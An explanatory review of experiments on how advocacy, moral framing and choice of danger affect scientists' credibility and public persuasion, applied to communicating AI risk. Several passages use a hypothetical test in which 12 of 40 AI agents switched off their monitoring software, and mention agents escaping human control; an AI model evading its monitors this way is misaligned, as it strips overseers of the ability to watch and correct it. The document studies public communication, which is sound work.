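Respondents may have warmed to van Weel for reasons other than his recommendation. In the advocating version, he also mentioned that he had removed the tiles from his own garden and built a ditch to collect rainwater, and he admitted that the effects of climate policy are hard to calculate. Any of these details could make a professor more likeable. Removing garden tiles is also among the least controversial climate measures. Although respondents warmed to him more after reading the advocating version, those with gardens generally felt no more called on to change them.

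### What the effects depend on

*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on scientists who campaign on climate and the environment. The researchers found no consistent evidence that campaigning helps or harms scientists' credibility, and the effects that do appear are mostly modest, according to Lancaster University's *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*. They attribute the mixed results to differences in the advocate, the audience, the form of advocacy, and the political and social setting.

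Researchers have varied the advocate less than other parts of these experiments. Wilson and van Weel are both men, and one of the researchers who ran the Facebook experiment notes in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust* that Wilson looked like a stereotypical scientist, older and white. A woman or a nonwhite scientist might have less freedom to advocate. The advocate's own conduct matters too. Van Sebille and colleagues cite experiments in which climate researchers lost much of their credibility when people learned that they had large carbon footprints. An AI researcher who calls for restraint while working on more capable models may face a similar objection.

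Audiences differ mainly by politics and by how much they already care about the issue. In the Dutch study, respondents who worried about climate change rated van Weel higher when he advocated, and those who worried little rated him lower (p = 0.029). That resembles the political split in the mask study. Each result is weak alone, but they deserve more attention together because they hint at the same pattern in different countries and on different topics. However, Beall and colleagues found that political views explained little of the variation in their results.

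The form of advocacy seems to make the largest difference. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) studied activism, meaning direct public action such as rallies and blockades, in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*. In their first study, 491 Americans each read statements by two environmental scientists. One attended rallies, wrote to politicians and saw no strong divide between research and activism. The other gave talks and interviews as "a neutral expert". Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 against 5.65 out of 7) but about equally moral (5.53 against 5.55), and agreed with both statements about equally.

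The activist had told readers that her research was closely tied to her politics, so this difference may owe as much to that statement as to the rallies. The result is still useful for anyone who worries about sounding moral, because readers thought a little less of her ability but did not doubt her character.

The second study asked 636 participants to rate both a scientist whom police had recently arrested for helping to block freight trains and a colleague who taught classes and organized lectures. The arrested scientist scored 0.82 points lower on expertise and 1.00 lower on benevolence, out of 7. Participants rated the trustworthiness of the arrested scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, compared with 8.15 for the colleague's, and trust in the whole research field was slightly lower too. Even participants who called themselves activists had less confidence in the arrested scientist's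 findings (8.10 against 8.88). Having each participant rate both scientists probably widened the gap by inviting comparison, but the arrested scientist's own losses were still roughly twice as large as the loss that followed from recommending compulsory flu shots.

In *Out of the labs and into the streets*, Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025) had 2,856 Americans read about a legal march or an act of civil disobedience. They found that a scientist who took part was no less credible than one who only endorsed it. This seems to contradict the results above, but the experiment did not measure the credibility of a scientist who stayed out of the matter altogether. Both sets of results could hold if most of the loss in credibility comes from siding with the protesters, and little more from joining them.

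The political setting is the hardest factor to assess because nearly all these experiments took place in the United States. Thürmer and colleagues note that Americans who trust science are much more likely to want scientists involved in public life, whereas in some other countries this link is weaker or reversed. American results may therefore overstate how much advocacy divides audiences elsewhere.

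### Contested policies

One explanation for this pattern is that audiences object to advocacy only when the policy is contested. Surveys suggest this. In a 2021 survey cited by Van Sebille and colleagues, 74% of Americans and 70% of Germans said that climate scientists should advocate for specific climate policies. Scientific American reports that only 62% of Americans and 51% of Germans supported scientists who advocate carbon taxes. It also warns that people's abstract principles may not match how they react to a real case.

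The experiments support this explanation only in part. In Beall and colleagues' data, proposals that readers rated as more controversial tended to be worse for Wilson's credibility, with a correlation of about −0.58. Excluding compulsory flu shots weakens the correlation to about −0.35, and eight proposals are too few to distinguish either figure from zero. Proposing limits on coastal development improved his credibility, although readers found the idea fairly controversial. Masks were one of the most divisive subjects in the United States, yet recommending them did not reduce credibility overall.

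"Contested" may be too broad a description, because a policy can divide the country without threatening the person reading about it. Beall and colleagues suggest that recommending compulsory flu shots hurt Wilson because the shots would affect every reader's body, whereas few readers own land on the coast. If Kotcher and colleagues are right, recommending nuclear power hurt him for a different reason, which is that some readers thought it would make the problem worse. In both cases the reader has a personal reason to reject the advice, and public disagreement about the policy only roughly indicates how many readers have one.

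Beall and colleagues asked readers how controversial a policy was after a scientist had endorsed it, so it is unclear whether readers disliked the scientist because of the policy or called the policy controversial because they disliked him. To tell which, researchers would need to ask people what they think of the policy before the scientist endorses it.

### Expecting persuasion

Another explanation is that audiences already assume scientists want to persuade them, so they learn nothing new from an open recommendation. Beall and colleagues asked participants why they thought Wilson had written his piece. The published averages imply that even participants who read only about the dangers gave an average rating of about 5.1 out of 7 to the idea that he wanted to persuade people to act.

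But seeming to persuade did not always make Wilson less credible. Adding a proposal made readers see him as more of a persuader on every topic, most of all on severe weather, where that rating rose by about 1.2 points. His credibility on severe weather also rose, by about a quarter of a point with either proposal, although it should have fallen most there if people distrusted scientists for trying to persuade them. Across the four topics, once Beall and colleagues had accounted for the other motives, readers who saw him as more of a persuader rated him as slightly more credible or no different.

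Readers seemed to care less about whether Wilson wanted to persuade them than about why. On most topics, the motive most strongly linked to his credibility was a wish to serve the public. His call for compulsory flu shots lowered readers' belief in that motive by 0.37 points and in his wish to give impartial information by 0.68, and raised their suspicion that he had political motives by 0.54. Beall and colleagues estimate that readers' weaker belief in his wish to serve the public accounts for 0.15 of the 0.38 points he lost in credibility. That estimate is uncertain because they did not assign the motives at random, and readers angry about compulsory shots may rate him lower on every question.

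The evidence that expectations matter is better. Beall and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney told some people that climate scientists mostly aim to inform and others that they mostly aim to persuade. A persuasive message raised trust among people who expected persuasion and lowered it among those who expected information. A purely informative message also did better among people who expected information. Scientists may therefore lose more trust by departing from the role people expect of them than by advocating.

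This also affects how to read the experiments in which making a recommendation did not lower a scientist's credibility, since the audience may have already discounted him. Conservatives in the Facebook experiment rated Wilson lower than liberals did whether or not he advocated anything. They may have assumed that any climate scientist wanted something from them, and if so, he would have gained little by keeping quiet about policy.

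### A pause and incident reporting

No published experiment appears to have compared an AI researcher's policy recommendations in this way, so the studies of masks, flu and climate can only suggest what might happen. Suppose the researcher whose test found that 12 of 40 agents switched off their monitoring software ends her talk by recommending either that companies be required to report such incidents to the government or that they pause training more powerful models.

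Incident reporting resembles severe weather alerts and solar rebates. It requires nothing of most listeners, and it follows from the researcher's findings, since a government needs reports to know how often AI agents escape monitoring. Recommending it would probably leave her credibility unchanged or raise it slightly, though a company that would have to file the reports might see it differently.

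The effect of her calling for a pause is harder to predict. If audiences punish scientists for backing contested policies, she should lose some credibility, though perhaps no more than the 0.38 points Wilson lost for backing compulsory flu shots. If the loss depends on how much the policy would hurt the listener, it should occur mainly among people who expect to suffer from a pause, such as investors and employees of AI companies. People with no such stake may see halting a company's training run as more like limiting construction on a distant coast.

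She could also run into the problem Wilson had with nuclear power. A listener may not see how a pause in training new models would make existing agents safer, and may conclude that she has misunderstood her own result. She could reduce that risk by explaining the connection, for example that more capable agents might switch off their monitors in ways no test would catch.

The effect would also depend on what listeners expect from the speaker. A call for a pause would not surprise them if it came from a researcher who has campaigned for years, so it might do her credibility no further harm, although much of the audience may have discounted her already. An engineer introduced as a neutral expert would depart from that role by making the same call. The engineer has more credibility to lose and, by the logic of the 2012 experiment, might do better to say at the start that the talk will end with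 a recommendation.

Public ratings also don't measure what a scientist's colleagues think of her. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?* (Messling, Lu and van Eck, 2025) distinguishes a scientist's credibility with the public from her credibility with other scientists, who may question an advocate's ability to produce objective knowledge. An AI researcher who calls for a pause is asking many of her peers to stop their work, and those peers are best able to tell the public whether her test was sound.

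## Moral and practical arguments about algorithms

The experiments on scientists varied what the audience knew about the speaker, but moral wording may also work through the argument itself. In the closest direct test of this on a subject related to AI, *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) presented some American adults with moral arguments against a technology and others with practical ones. One study, with 2,151 people, concerned technology that governments use to watch for crime. Two others, with 1,590 and 1,015 people, concerned hiring algorithms, which help companies choose among job applicants.

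### Equal persuasion, different convictions

Participants in the first two studies first read a neutral description of who uses the technology and what it does. They rated their support for it from 1 to 7. They also answered two questions about moral conviction, on how far their position was connected to their core moral beliefs and to their beliefs about fundamental right and wrong. A week later, they read a randomly assigned message and answered the same questions again. The third study took place in a single session.

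The control group received only the neutral description. All the other messages began with that description, then gave the technology's disadvantages and a factual example of them. The moral argument against surveillance had two versions, one with words such as "harm" and "misuse" and the other with words such as "intrusive" and "liberty". The moral argument against hiring algorithms used words such as "immoral", "harmful" and "bias". The practical arguments presented both technologies as inefficient and too expensive, with words such as "costly" and "unfeasible".

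The table gives the effect of each message compared with the control, in standard deviations:

| Study | Message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Crime surveillance | Moral (harm) | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| | Moral (liberty) | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| | Practical | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| 2. Hiring algorithms | Moral | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| | Practical | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| 3. Hiring algorithms | Moral | −0.78 | +0.55 |
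| | Practical | −0.67 | −0.20 |

All of these effects are statistically significant except the −0.10 in the first study (p = .08). An effect of 0.44 is moderate. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the moral message would be more opposed to the technology than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 62% of the time. The effects may have been larger in the third study because its participants had not stated an opinion a week earlier and so had no previous answer to stick to.

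Moral and practical arguments were about equally persuasive in every study, which suggests that readers did not discount the moral ones. The widest gap between them, 0.11 in the third study, could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of argument also made people see the technology as riskier.

Moral and practical arguments had opposite effects on moral conviction. People who read that a hiring algorithm was a waste of money became about as opposed to it as people who read that it was immoral, but they were less inclined to treat the question as one of right and wrong. In the third study, the practical messages made people more certain of their position (0.20) and more extreme in it (0.44), so they did not simply weaken people's opinions. People can apparently become firmly opposed to a technology because of its cost.

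The first study is weaker evidence than the other two. Kodapanakkal and colleagues designed it to test whether a moral argument works best on people who already care about the value it invokes. They found no sign of this, and noticed the changes in moral conviction only when they explored the data. They then predicted those changes before the second and third studies, and both predictions held.

Emotions may explain part of the difference. Readers of the moral message about hiring algorithms felt 0.23 to 0.42 standard deviations more anger and disgust than the control group, while readers of the practical message did not. Readers of the practical message thought more about financial cost, and people who thought more about cost tended to have weaker moral convictions. But Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not manipulate these reactions separately, and anger was linked to moral conviction in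 only one of the two studies that measured it.

The length of a message probably matters too. In an earlier experiment by Van Zant and Moore, moral and practical justifications did not differ in how much they moralized people's attitudes, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues suspect the messages were too short. So a researcher who adds one moral sentence to a talk full of data might barely change her audience's moral convictions.

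### Willingness to compromise

The third study also measured whether moral arguments make people less willing to compromise, in three ways.

Participants read about two candidates for mayor who both agreed with them about the hiring algorithm. One would vote against any proposal that did not match their shared position. The other would make concessions in return for gains on other issues that mattered to the participant. Participants rated how likely they were to support each candidate, and then how likely they were to work with each of two managers who differed in the same way.

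Participants also played a negotiation game with real payoffs. Each player chose one of six policies, ranging from full use of the algorithm to no use at all, and believed the other player held the opposite view. They reached a deal only if both chose the same policy. The measure of compromise was the share of the payoff that a participant's chosen policy would give the other player.

The moral message made people somewhat less flexible. Compared with the control group, its readers gave more support to the uncompromising candidate (by 0.22 standard deviations) and manager (0.15), and offered less in the game (0.16). Compared with readers of the practical message, they gave more support to the uncompromising candidate (0.16) and were less willing to work with the compromising manager (0.25). The other differences between the moral and practical messages were in the same direction but too small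 to rule out chance, including the gap in the game, which the published figures imply was about 0.10.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues also expected practical arguments to make people more willing to compromise than the control group, but this did not happen on any measure. Practical arguments seem only to avoid the rigidity that moral arguments produce.

These effects are small. At an effect size of 0.16, a random reader of the moral message would offer less in the game than a random member of the control group about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Small shifts can still matter when a vote is close. Suppose a bill requires outside inspectors to approve every AI agent before it goes on sale, and its sponsors can win a majority only by exempting small companies. Supporters persuaded by a moral argument would be slightly more likely to back a politician who votes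 against the weakened version.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues accept that moralizing an audience may be beneficial if the new attitude is morally correct. But they worry about stalemate, where neither side will compromise and the problem goes unsolved.

The choice between candidates also comes close to measuring insensitivity to consequences, since backing the uncompromising candidate meant giving up gains elsewhere. However, no participants learned that the algorithm had performed better or worse than expected, so the study does not show whether people with a new moral conviction would keep it after seeing good results.

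### Arguments from cost and arguments from evidence

The practical messages used arguments about cost, and none relied on evidence of danger, so the results can't show how a moral frame compares with an evidence frame. A practical frame is also hard to imagine for warnings of extinction, since people object to extinction mainly for reasons other than cost.

Every persuasive message, including the moral ones, also ended with a factual example. In moral messages, this example showed the harm described, while in practical messages it showed waste or inefficiency. The studies therefore compared moral and practical arguments that were backed by different facts.

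It is uncertain whether the moral words or the examples of harm changed people's convictions. Some psychologists think that people moralize an issue when they perceive harm in it. If so, a plain report that an algorithm had rejected qualified women might strengthen moral conviction without any moral words, and sticking to the evidence would not help advocates avoid the loss of flexibility. To find out, researchers would need to give everyone the same example of harm but give only half of them the moral argument.

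Kodapanakkal and colleagues did not ask participants how honest or competent the writer of each message seemed. Moral wording could have made the writer seem less credible while the moral argument made up for it, leaving the total effect on attitudes the same. Moral messages persuaded as well as practical ones, which is good evidence that they can persuade but much weaker evidence that audiences think no less of their writers.

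The result may also depend on the audience. Kodapanakkal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Luttrell and others in which practical arguments persuaded people only if their attitudes had no moral basis. Participants in the algorithm studies began with moderate moral convictions, averaging 4.65 to 5 out of 7, yet practical arguments still moved them. But big-data technology is much less politicized than abortion or immigration, and Kodapanakkal and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to such issues. All their participants were Americans recruited through Prolific.

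### Justice and biased AI

Another set of experiments tested moral values in messages about AI itself. The FrameWorks Institute is an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises advocates on how to talk about bias in AI. The institute uses "bias" to mean that AI trained on data from an unequal society tends to repeat the inequality. For example, police software that learns from past arrests may send more officers to Black neighborhoods that police already patrol too heavily.

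The institute published the research in May 2026, but its three survey experiments ran from July 2022 to March 2023, around the time ChatGPT first appeared. The 7,867 US adults who took part each read one of 32 short messages, or none if they were in a control group. The messages included definitions of AI, metaphors, explanations of how bias gets into AI, and appeals to values. Participants then answered questions on topics such as whether AI is biased, whom it harms, and which policies they supported.

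Three messages in the second survey appealed to fairness, rights and justice respectively, but were otherwise similar. Each began with a principle that "we believe" as a society, said that companies put profit above the public interest, and urged people to demand corporate accountability. The institute later recommended only the appeal to justice, which it reports helped people see that biased AI harms communities of color and low-income communities.

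This is weaker support for moral language than it seems. According to the FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement, the justice message included the claim that AI causes "disproportionate harm" to Black, Brown and low-income communities. The fairness message was about AI keeping resources and opportunities from people, and the rights message was about AI violating their rights. The survey then asked participants whether biased AI harms racial and ethnic minorities and whether it disproportionately affects people of color. Readers of the justice message may have agreed more often because they had just read nearly the same claim, regardless of how they felt about justice.

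The supplement gives no figures for the three appeals to values, or for the effect of any message on support for policies, though the second survey asked about ten of them. It does give figures for some of the explanations and metaphors, as percentage changes compared with the control group:

- Explaining that people are involved at every stage of building AI reduced agreement that AI doesn't need humans, by 4.4% in one version and 6.2% in another.
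- Describing AI as amplifying society's biases reduced agreement that AI is unbiased by 4.0%.
- Describing AI as an echo of society's biases increased agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by only 1.8%, which could be chance. A version that also spoke of an unbalanced society, in which the powerful have most of the control, increased it by 6.5%.

The two versions of the echo metaphor come closest to testing what a moral element adds, because the stronger one describes an injustice and hints at who benefits from it. The results may show that a mild accusation makes a warning about AI more convincing, but the institute compared readers of each version with people who had read nothing, not with readers of the other version. The institute also tested the amplification metaphor with and without the theme of power, and reports no similar gain from adding it.

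The institute tested 32 messages, so some of the successes are probably flukes. If it had checked each message on only five outcomes, it would have made 160 comparisons, and about eight would have passed its usual threshold by chance even if no message had any effect. The institute lowered this risk by checking its survey results against interviews and focus groups, although those methods can't measure the size of an effect.

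The surveys named no speaker and did not measure trust, so they can't show whether an audience discounts someone who talks about justice. They do show that explanations can change what people believe about AI without appealing to values. These explanations describe how biased data leads to biased results but cite no measurements or incidents, so they are not quite evidence frames.

The institute's focus groups came closer to combining moral concern with evidence. In August 2023, 36 people discussed examples of how police, social workers and health insurers use AI. Each example described the data involved and the people harmed. The participants all agreed that AI should not cause harm. The institute says the examples moved the conversation away from AI as an existential threat.

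The FrameWorks Institute recommends telling audiences that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are", and found in interviews and focus groups that this reassured people who had thought AI could take over. The institute counts that as a success because it wants people to think about present harms and the policies that could prevent them. The same result is a problem for anyone who wants the public to take existential risk seriously. An AI agent does not have to be conscious to switch off the software that monitors it, so people who feel safe for this reason may dismiss a warning that doesn't depend on consciousness.

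In August 2026 the FrameWorks Institute turned its findings into a guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*. Groups that campaign against biased AI and groups that warn about losing control of AI may end up working against each other, even where they want similar regulations.

### How believable moral messages are

The studies of algorithms and AI bias measured what people thought of the technology, whereas Huang, Yang and Chu (2022), in *Framing Climate Change Impacts as Moral Violations*, measured how believable people found the message itself. They showed each of 169 American students, and later each of 206 Mechanical Turk workers, one of seven short messages that presented an effect of climate change as a moral violation. Some appealed to care or fairness, using topics such as human health and global inequality. Others appealed to loyalty, authority or purity,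 using topics such as national security, harm to God's creation and polluted water. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was on a scale from 1 to 7.

The students and the workers both found the messages about care and fairness more credible. The correlation between message type and credibility was 0.36 among the students and 0.25 among the workers. The gap seemed wider among liberals than among conservatives, although this difference was of borderline statistical significance in both the student and worker groups.

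Huang and colleagues conclude that some moral messages are more effective than others because they are more credible. Participants who found their message credible supported climate policies more (correlations of 0.35 and 0.47). But those who read the more credible kind of message supported the policies no more than those who read the less credible kind (correlations of −0.06 and −0.01). A simpler explanation for the link between credibility and support is that people who already favor climate policy tend to believe messages about climate change, whichever value the message appeals to.

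All seven messages were moral, so the study can't show whether a moral message is less credible than a neutral one. The messages also made different factual claims. Scientists can measure how heat affects human health, but not harm to God's creation. Huang and colleagues suggest that the messages about care and fairness may have seemed more scientific. If that is right, a moral warning is about as believable as the factual claim it contains. A researcher who says it is wrong to gamble with people's lives would then gain more credibility by adding her test results than by choosing a different moral principle.

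A later experiment included the neutral comparison. In *Green and Good?*, Troy, Eng and Skurka (2024) gave 715 US adults a short statement about human-caused climate change. Most also received a moral argument based on care, fairness, group loyalty, authority or purity. None of the five arguments clearly changed support for environmental policies. Together they accounted for 0.6% of the variation in participants' answers, while participants' own moral values accounted for another 29%.

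Troy and colleagues also asked how convincing, informative, powerful and memorable the message was, which is not the same as asking whether it was credible. People who did not care strongly about the value behind the care message rated it lower than the neutral statement. People who did care strongly about that value rated the message at most slightly higher than the neutral statement, and the difference could be due to chance. The message about group loyalty had the same pattern. A moral argument can apparently put off listeners who don't share its values without winning much extra approval from those who do.

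Troy and colleagues also tested for side effects and found few. On average, the moral messages did not make people angrier at those who disagreed with them about the environment, or less willing to have such people as friends or colleagues. The clearest exception was the message about fairness, which made conservatives less willing to associate with people who disagreed and made extreme liberals more willing, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

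These results don't contradict the studies of algorithms. Troy and colleagues measured moral conviction only before participants read the message, and did not measure willingness to compromise. Americans have also argued about climate change for a long time, and many participants had probably settled their views years earlier. Opinions about hiring algorithms were newer and easier to moralize. Opinions about AI risk may be more like these, at least among people who have not thought much about it.

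### Slogans and later studies

A moral message could also affect how people respond to later evidence. In *Using Moralization as a Persuasion Strategy in Public Health Messages*, Arhiri, Gherman and Holman (2022) tested this on 612 Romanians who had never smoked or vaped. Participants saw what they believed was a planned public health advertisement. Depending on the group, it read "Vaping saves lives!", "Vaping kills!" or meaningless Latin.

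They then imagined that a study had come out a year later, comparing smokers who had switched completely to e-cigarettes with smokers who had not. In one version, those who switched had a 95% lower risk of cancer and a similarly reduced risk of heart disease. In the other, switching made no difference. The two studies used the same methods, and in both the researchers had no funding from tobacco or vaping companies. Participants rated how trustworthy and useful the study was on 13 questions, which gave a total between 13 and 78:

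| Advertisement | Trust when switching helped | Trust when switching made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Vaping saves lives!" | 47.0 | 34.5 |
| Latin text | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| "Vaping kills!" | 30.4 | 53.2 |

The slogan "Vaping kills!" lowered trust in the favorable study by about 7 points and raised trust in the unfavorable one by about 13. "Vaping saves lives!" had the reverse effect. General trust in science was about the same in every group, so the slogans seem to have changed how people judged vaping research but not science as a whole.

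Arhiri and colleagues attribute participants' doubts about the favorable study to moralization, but "Vaping kills!" is a descriptive claim and not obviously a moral frame. They count it as moral because it concerns harm to people, which most theories of moral psychology treat as a basic moral matter. Participants also had an ordinary reason to doubt the study. Health officials had apparently just told them that vaping is deadly, and people reasonably give less credit to a finding that conflicts with what a trusted source has told them. A dry official statement that vaping causes fatal disease might have had the same effect, but the experiment did not include one.

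There are also signs of errors in the data or the article. Arhiri and colleagues asked participants whether the study they had read showed a negative or positive effect on smokers' health, from −2 to +2. Those who had read that switching helped gave an average of −0.10, and those who had read that it made no difference gave 0.20. The researchers treat this as proof that participants had understood the studies, though the group that read that switching helped rated its effect less positively. They also report average moralization scores of 15.7 and 16.6 for the two slogans, but the maximum possible total for three questions on a five-point scale is 15. These may be reporting errors, but an effect this large from a three-word slogan needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

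If the effect is real, a moral message may harm someone other than the speaker. Suppose a campaign spends a year telling people that AI agents kill. If a researcher then reports that 12 of 40 agents switched off their monitoring software, her audience might be unusually ready to believe her. A colleague who later uses the same method to test an improved system, and finds that none of the 40 agents did so, would have a harder time being believed, even though he never made a moral claim.

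### When the cost arrives

In these studies, moral wording rarely made messages less persuasive. Moral arguments turned people against algorithms as effectively as practical ones did, and moral arguments about climate change did not change support for policies. The care and loyalty messages received lower ratings from people who did not strongly share those values, which was the closest thing to an immediate drawback.

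Moral arguments appear to make supporters slightly less willing to compromise once they have been persuaded, but the evidence comes from a single study of hiring algorithms. The evidence that moral arguments also make people less open to contrary findings is weaker still. None of these studies measured the speaker's credibility, so they could have missed an immediate loss of credibility from moral wording.

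The studies in this group measured effects only a few minutes after the persuasive message. The week's gap in the first two algorithm studies came before the message, and none of the studies report following up with participants later to see whether the effects lasted. If moral conviction fades within a month, it may be gone before any bill reaches a vote. It could also build up with repetition. Kodapanakkal and colleagues think that repeated messages might have larger effects than the single one they tested, and real campaigns repeat their messages often.

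This matters more for AI if supporters will need to change their position often. A law on AI agents may need revising every year as the agents and the methods for monitoring them change. People who support inspections because a test found a fault have a reason to reconsider when a later test shows that engineers have fixed it. Those who support inspections because they think selling untested agents is wrong may see no reason to reconsider, and they will sometimes be right, because one good test result does not make the next untested agent safe.

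## Extinction warnings compared with warnings of nearer harms

A campaigner who wants inspectors for AI agents has to choose which danger to warn about as well as how to word the warning. She could say that the agents will take jobs, that they will harm children, or that their successors may escape human control and kill everyone. Extinction came last in two tests that compared dangers like these, but this result is not evidence that audiences discount moral warnings.

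### Ranking 18 messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Their study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, included three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

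Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set, a method called maximum difference scaling. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. A score of zero means people picked it as the most and least compelling about equally often.

These forced choices stop people from giving every message a high mark, and each message came up about 3,500 times. But the scores are only relative. A respondent has to call one of the four messages the least compelling even if all of them, or none of them, would move that person to act. A low score therefore doesn't show that a message has no effect. The test had no control group and did not record whether anyone acted.

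Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored well, and their scores were the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score.

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics". The detailed results are less uniform, though existential risk did poorly in every group. It came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

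Three messages cover only a small part of what someone could say about a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme averaged zero. The messages also used different tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus or telling a story. Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that the theme mattered more than the tactic, but they did not compare moral wording with evidence. Short messages leave no room to argue for an unfamiliar claim, whereas a public event does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) covers one such event at Harvard.

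Social Change Lab's British trial also ranked extinction low. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index of willingness to act, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The top score is exactly 100, so this index is probably relative too, and the 14 doesn't necessarily mean that extinction warnings moved hardly anyone.

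Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American focus groups suggest caution about jobs, because although people cared a great deal about losing work to AI, they rarely saw it as a political matter and often felt it was up to them to retrain.

### Two receptive groups

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for the people campaigners could mobilize most easily. They used a June 2025 survey by the Seismic Foundation, which employs two of them. The survey covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents placed themselves between two opposing statements on each of 15 questions. The researchers reduced these answers to fewer dimensions and used an algorithm to sort people with similar views into 20 groups. They picked out five groups that were more worried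 about AI and more ready to take civic action, and the paper describes two of them.

"Tech-Positive Urbanites", who number about 20 million across the five countries, tend to be well educated and politically active. They use AI a lot and worry about how it will affect their careers. They are twice as likely as the average respondent to think AI could soon do almost everything in their job. "World Guardians", about 31 million people, tend to be somewhat older, better off and socially progressive. They feel their own jobs are fairly safe but worry about future generations, and 60% of them think there is too little regulation of AI.

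The researchers did not test the 18 messages on these groups, so they are using people's concerns to infer which messages would work. The reasoning is also partly circular, because they chose the groups for being worried and active. World Guardians worry mostly about other people, so a moral appeal on behalf of future generations may suit them better than a message about their own jobs.

### Why extinction might rank last

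Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail to mobilize people:

- People defend themselves against reminders of death by dismissing the message or holding more tightly to the views they already have.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI improves very quickly seems unrealistic.
- People engage more with things they can relate to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

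The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations apply to AI. The message test did not isolate any of them, though some of its results are relevant.

The idea that people avoid thinking about death does not explain the results well. Weapons of mass destruction also threaten to kill the reader, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality or mental health. The public paid attention to news about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Online searches on the subject surged in August 2025, and focus group participants repeatedly brought up such cases. People may find it easier to think about other people's deaths than their own, but that would not explain why messages about weapons did better.

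People who misjudge exponential growth should also see mass unemployment as remote, since it too depends on AI continuing to improve. Warnings about jobs nevertheless did best, perhaps because people have already seen layoffs and don't need to extrapolate.

The lack of a personal reference point explains more, but it does not explain everything. People aged 65 and over, many of whom have presumably retired, responded most strongly to messages about jobs and children. People without children ranked children second among the six themes. They may have been thinking of relatives or of strangers, and concern for strangers would be closer to moral concern than to self-interest.

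A simpler explanation is that most people think extinction is unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand may see no reason to sign a petition about it, even if she isn't afraid of death and understands exponential growth. She may also doubt that her signature would make a difference. The test did not measure either belief.

It is also unclear whether public concern about losing control of AI has changed. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the Seismic Foundation's survey as one of several showing concern steady at about 60%. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a fall from 67% to 36% in two years, citing the same foundation. Neither trend would show the effect of extinction messages, because many other things about AI changed over the same period.

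### Belief in extinction and in present harms

Critics of extinction warnings say that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi tested how these warnings affect people's beliefs, though people can believe a warning without wanting to act on it.

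Hoes and Gilardi ran three experiments between February and June 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. For consistency, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

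The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The P values are corrected for the large number of hypotheses.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below .01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | .01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | .25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below .01 |
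| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurred | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

The five extinction headlines made people a quarter of a point more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. This counts against the idea that most of the public dismisses such warnings, although the change was small and five headlines is little exposure.

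Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, so there is little sign of distraction. The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the second experiment. The third experiment did not replicate it, and its published figures are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points. The two estimates differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a difference in design may explain the gap. The third experiment had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement, whereas the second asked them to rate one chosen at random.

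In the third experiment, participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate ones but rated their impact about the same. This fits the simpler explanation for extinction's low rank. People seem to accept that a catastrophe would be serious but doubt that it will happen.

One reason extinction warnings do not distract people from nearer harms may be that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others, as the essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues. When the website Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 concerns, a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Hoes and Gilardi found that existential and immediate risks formed separate factors, but the two findings are compatible because people can differ in how much they worry about AI overall and still distinguish between its dangers.

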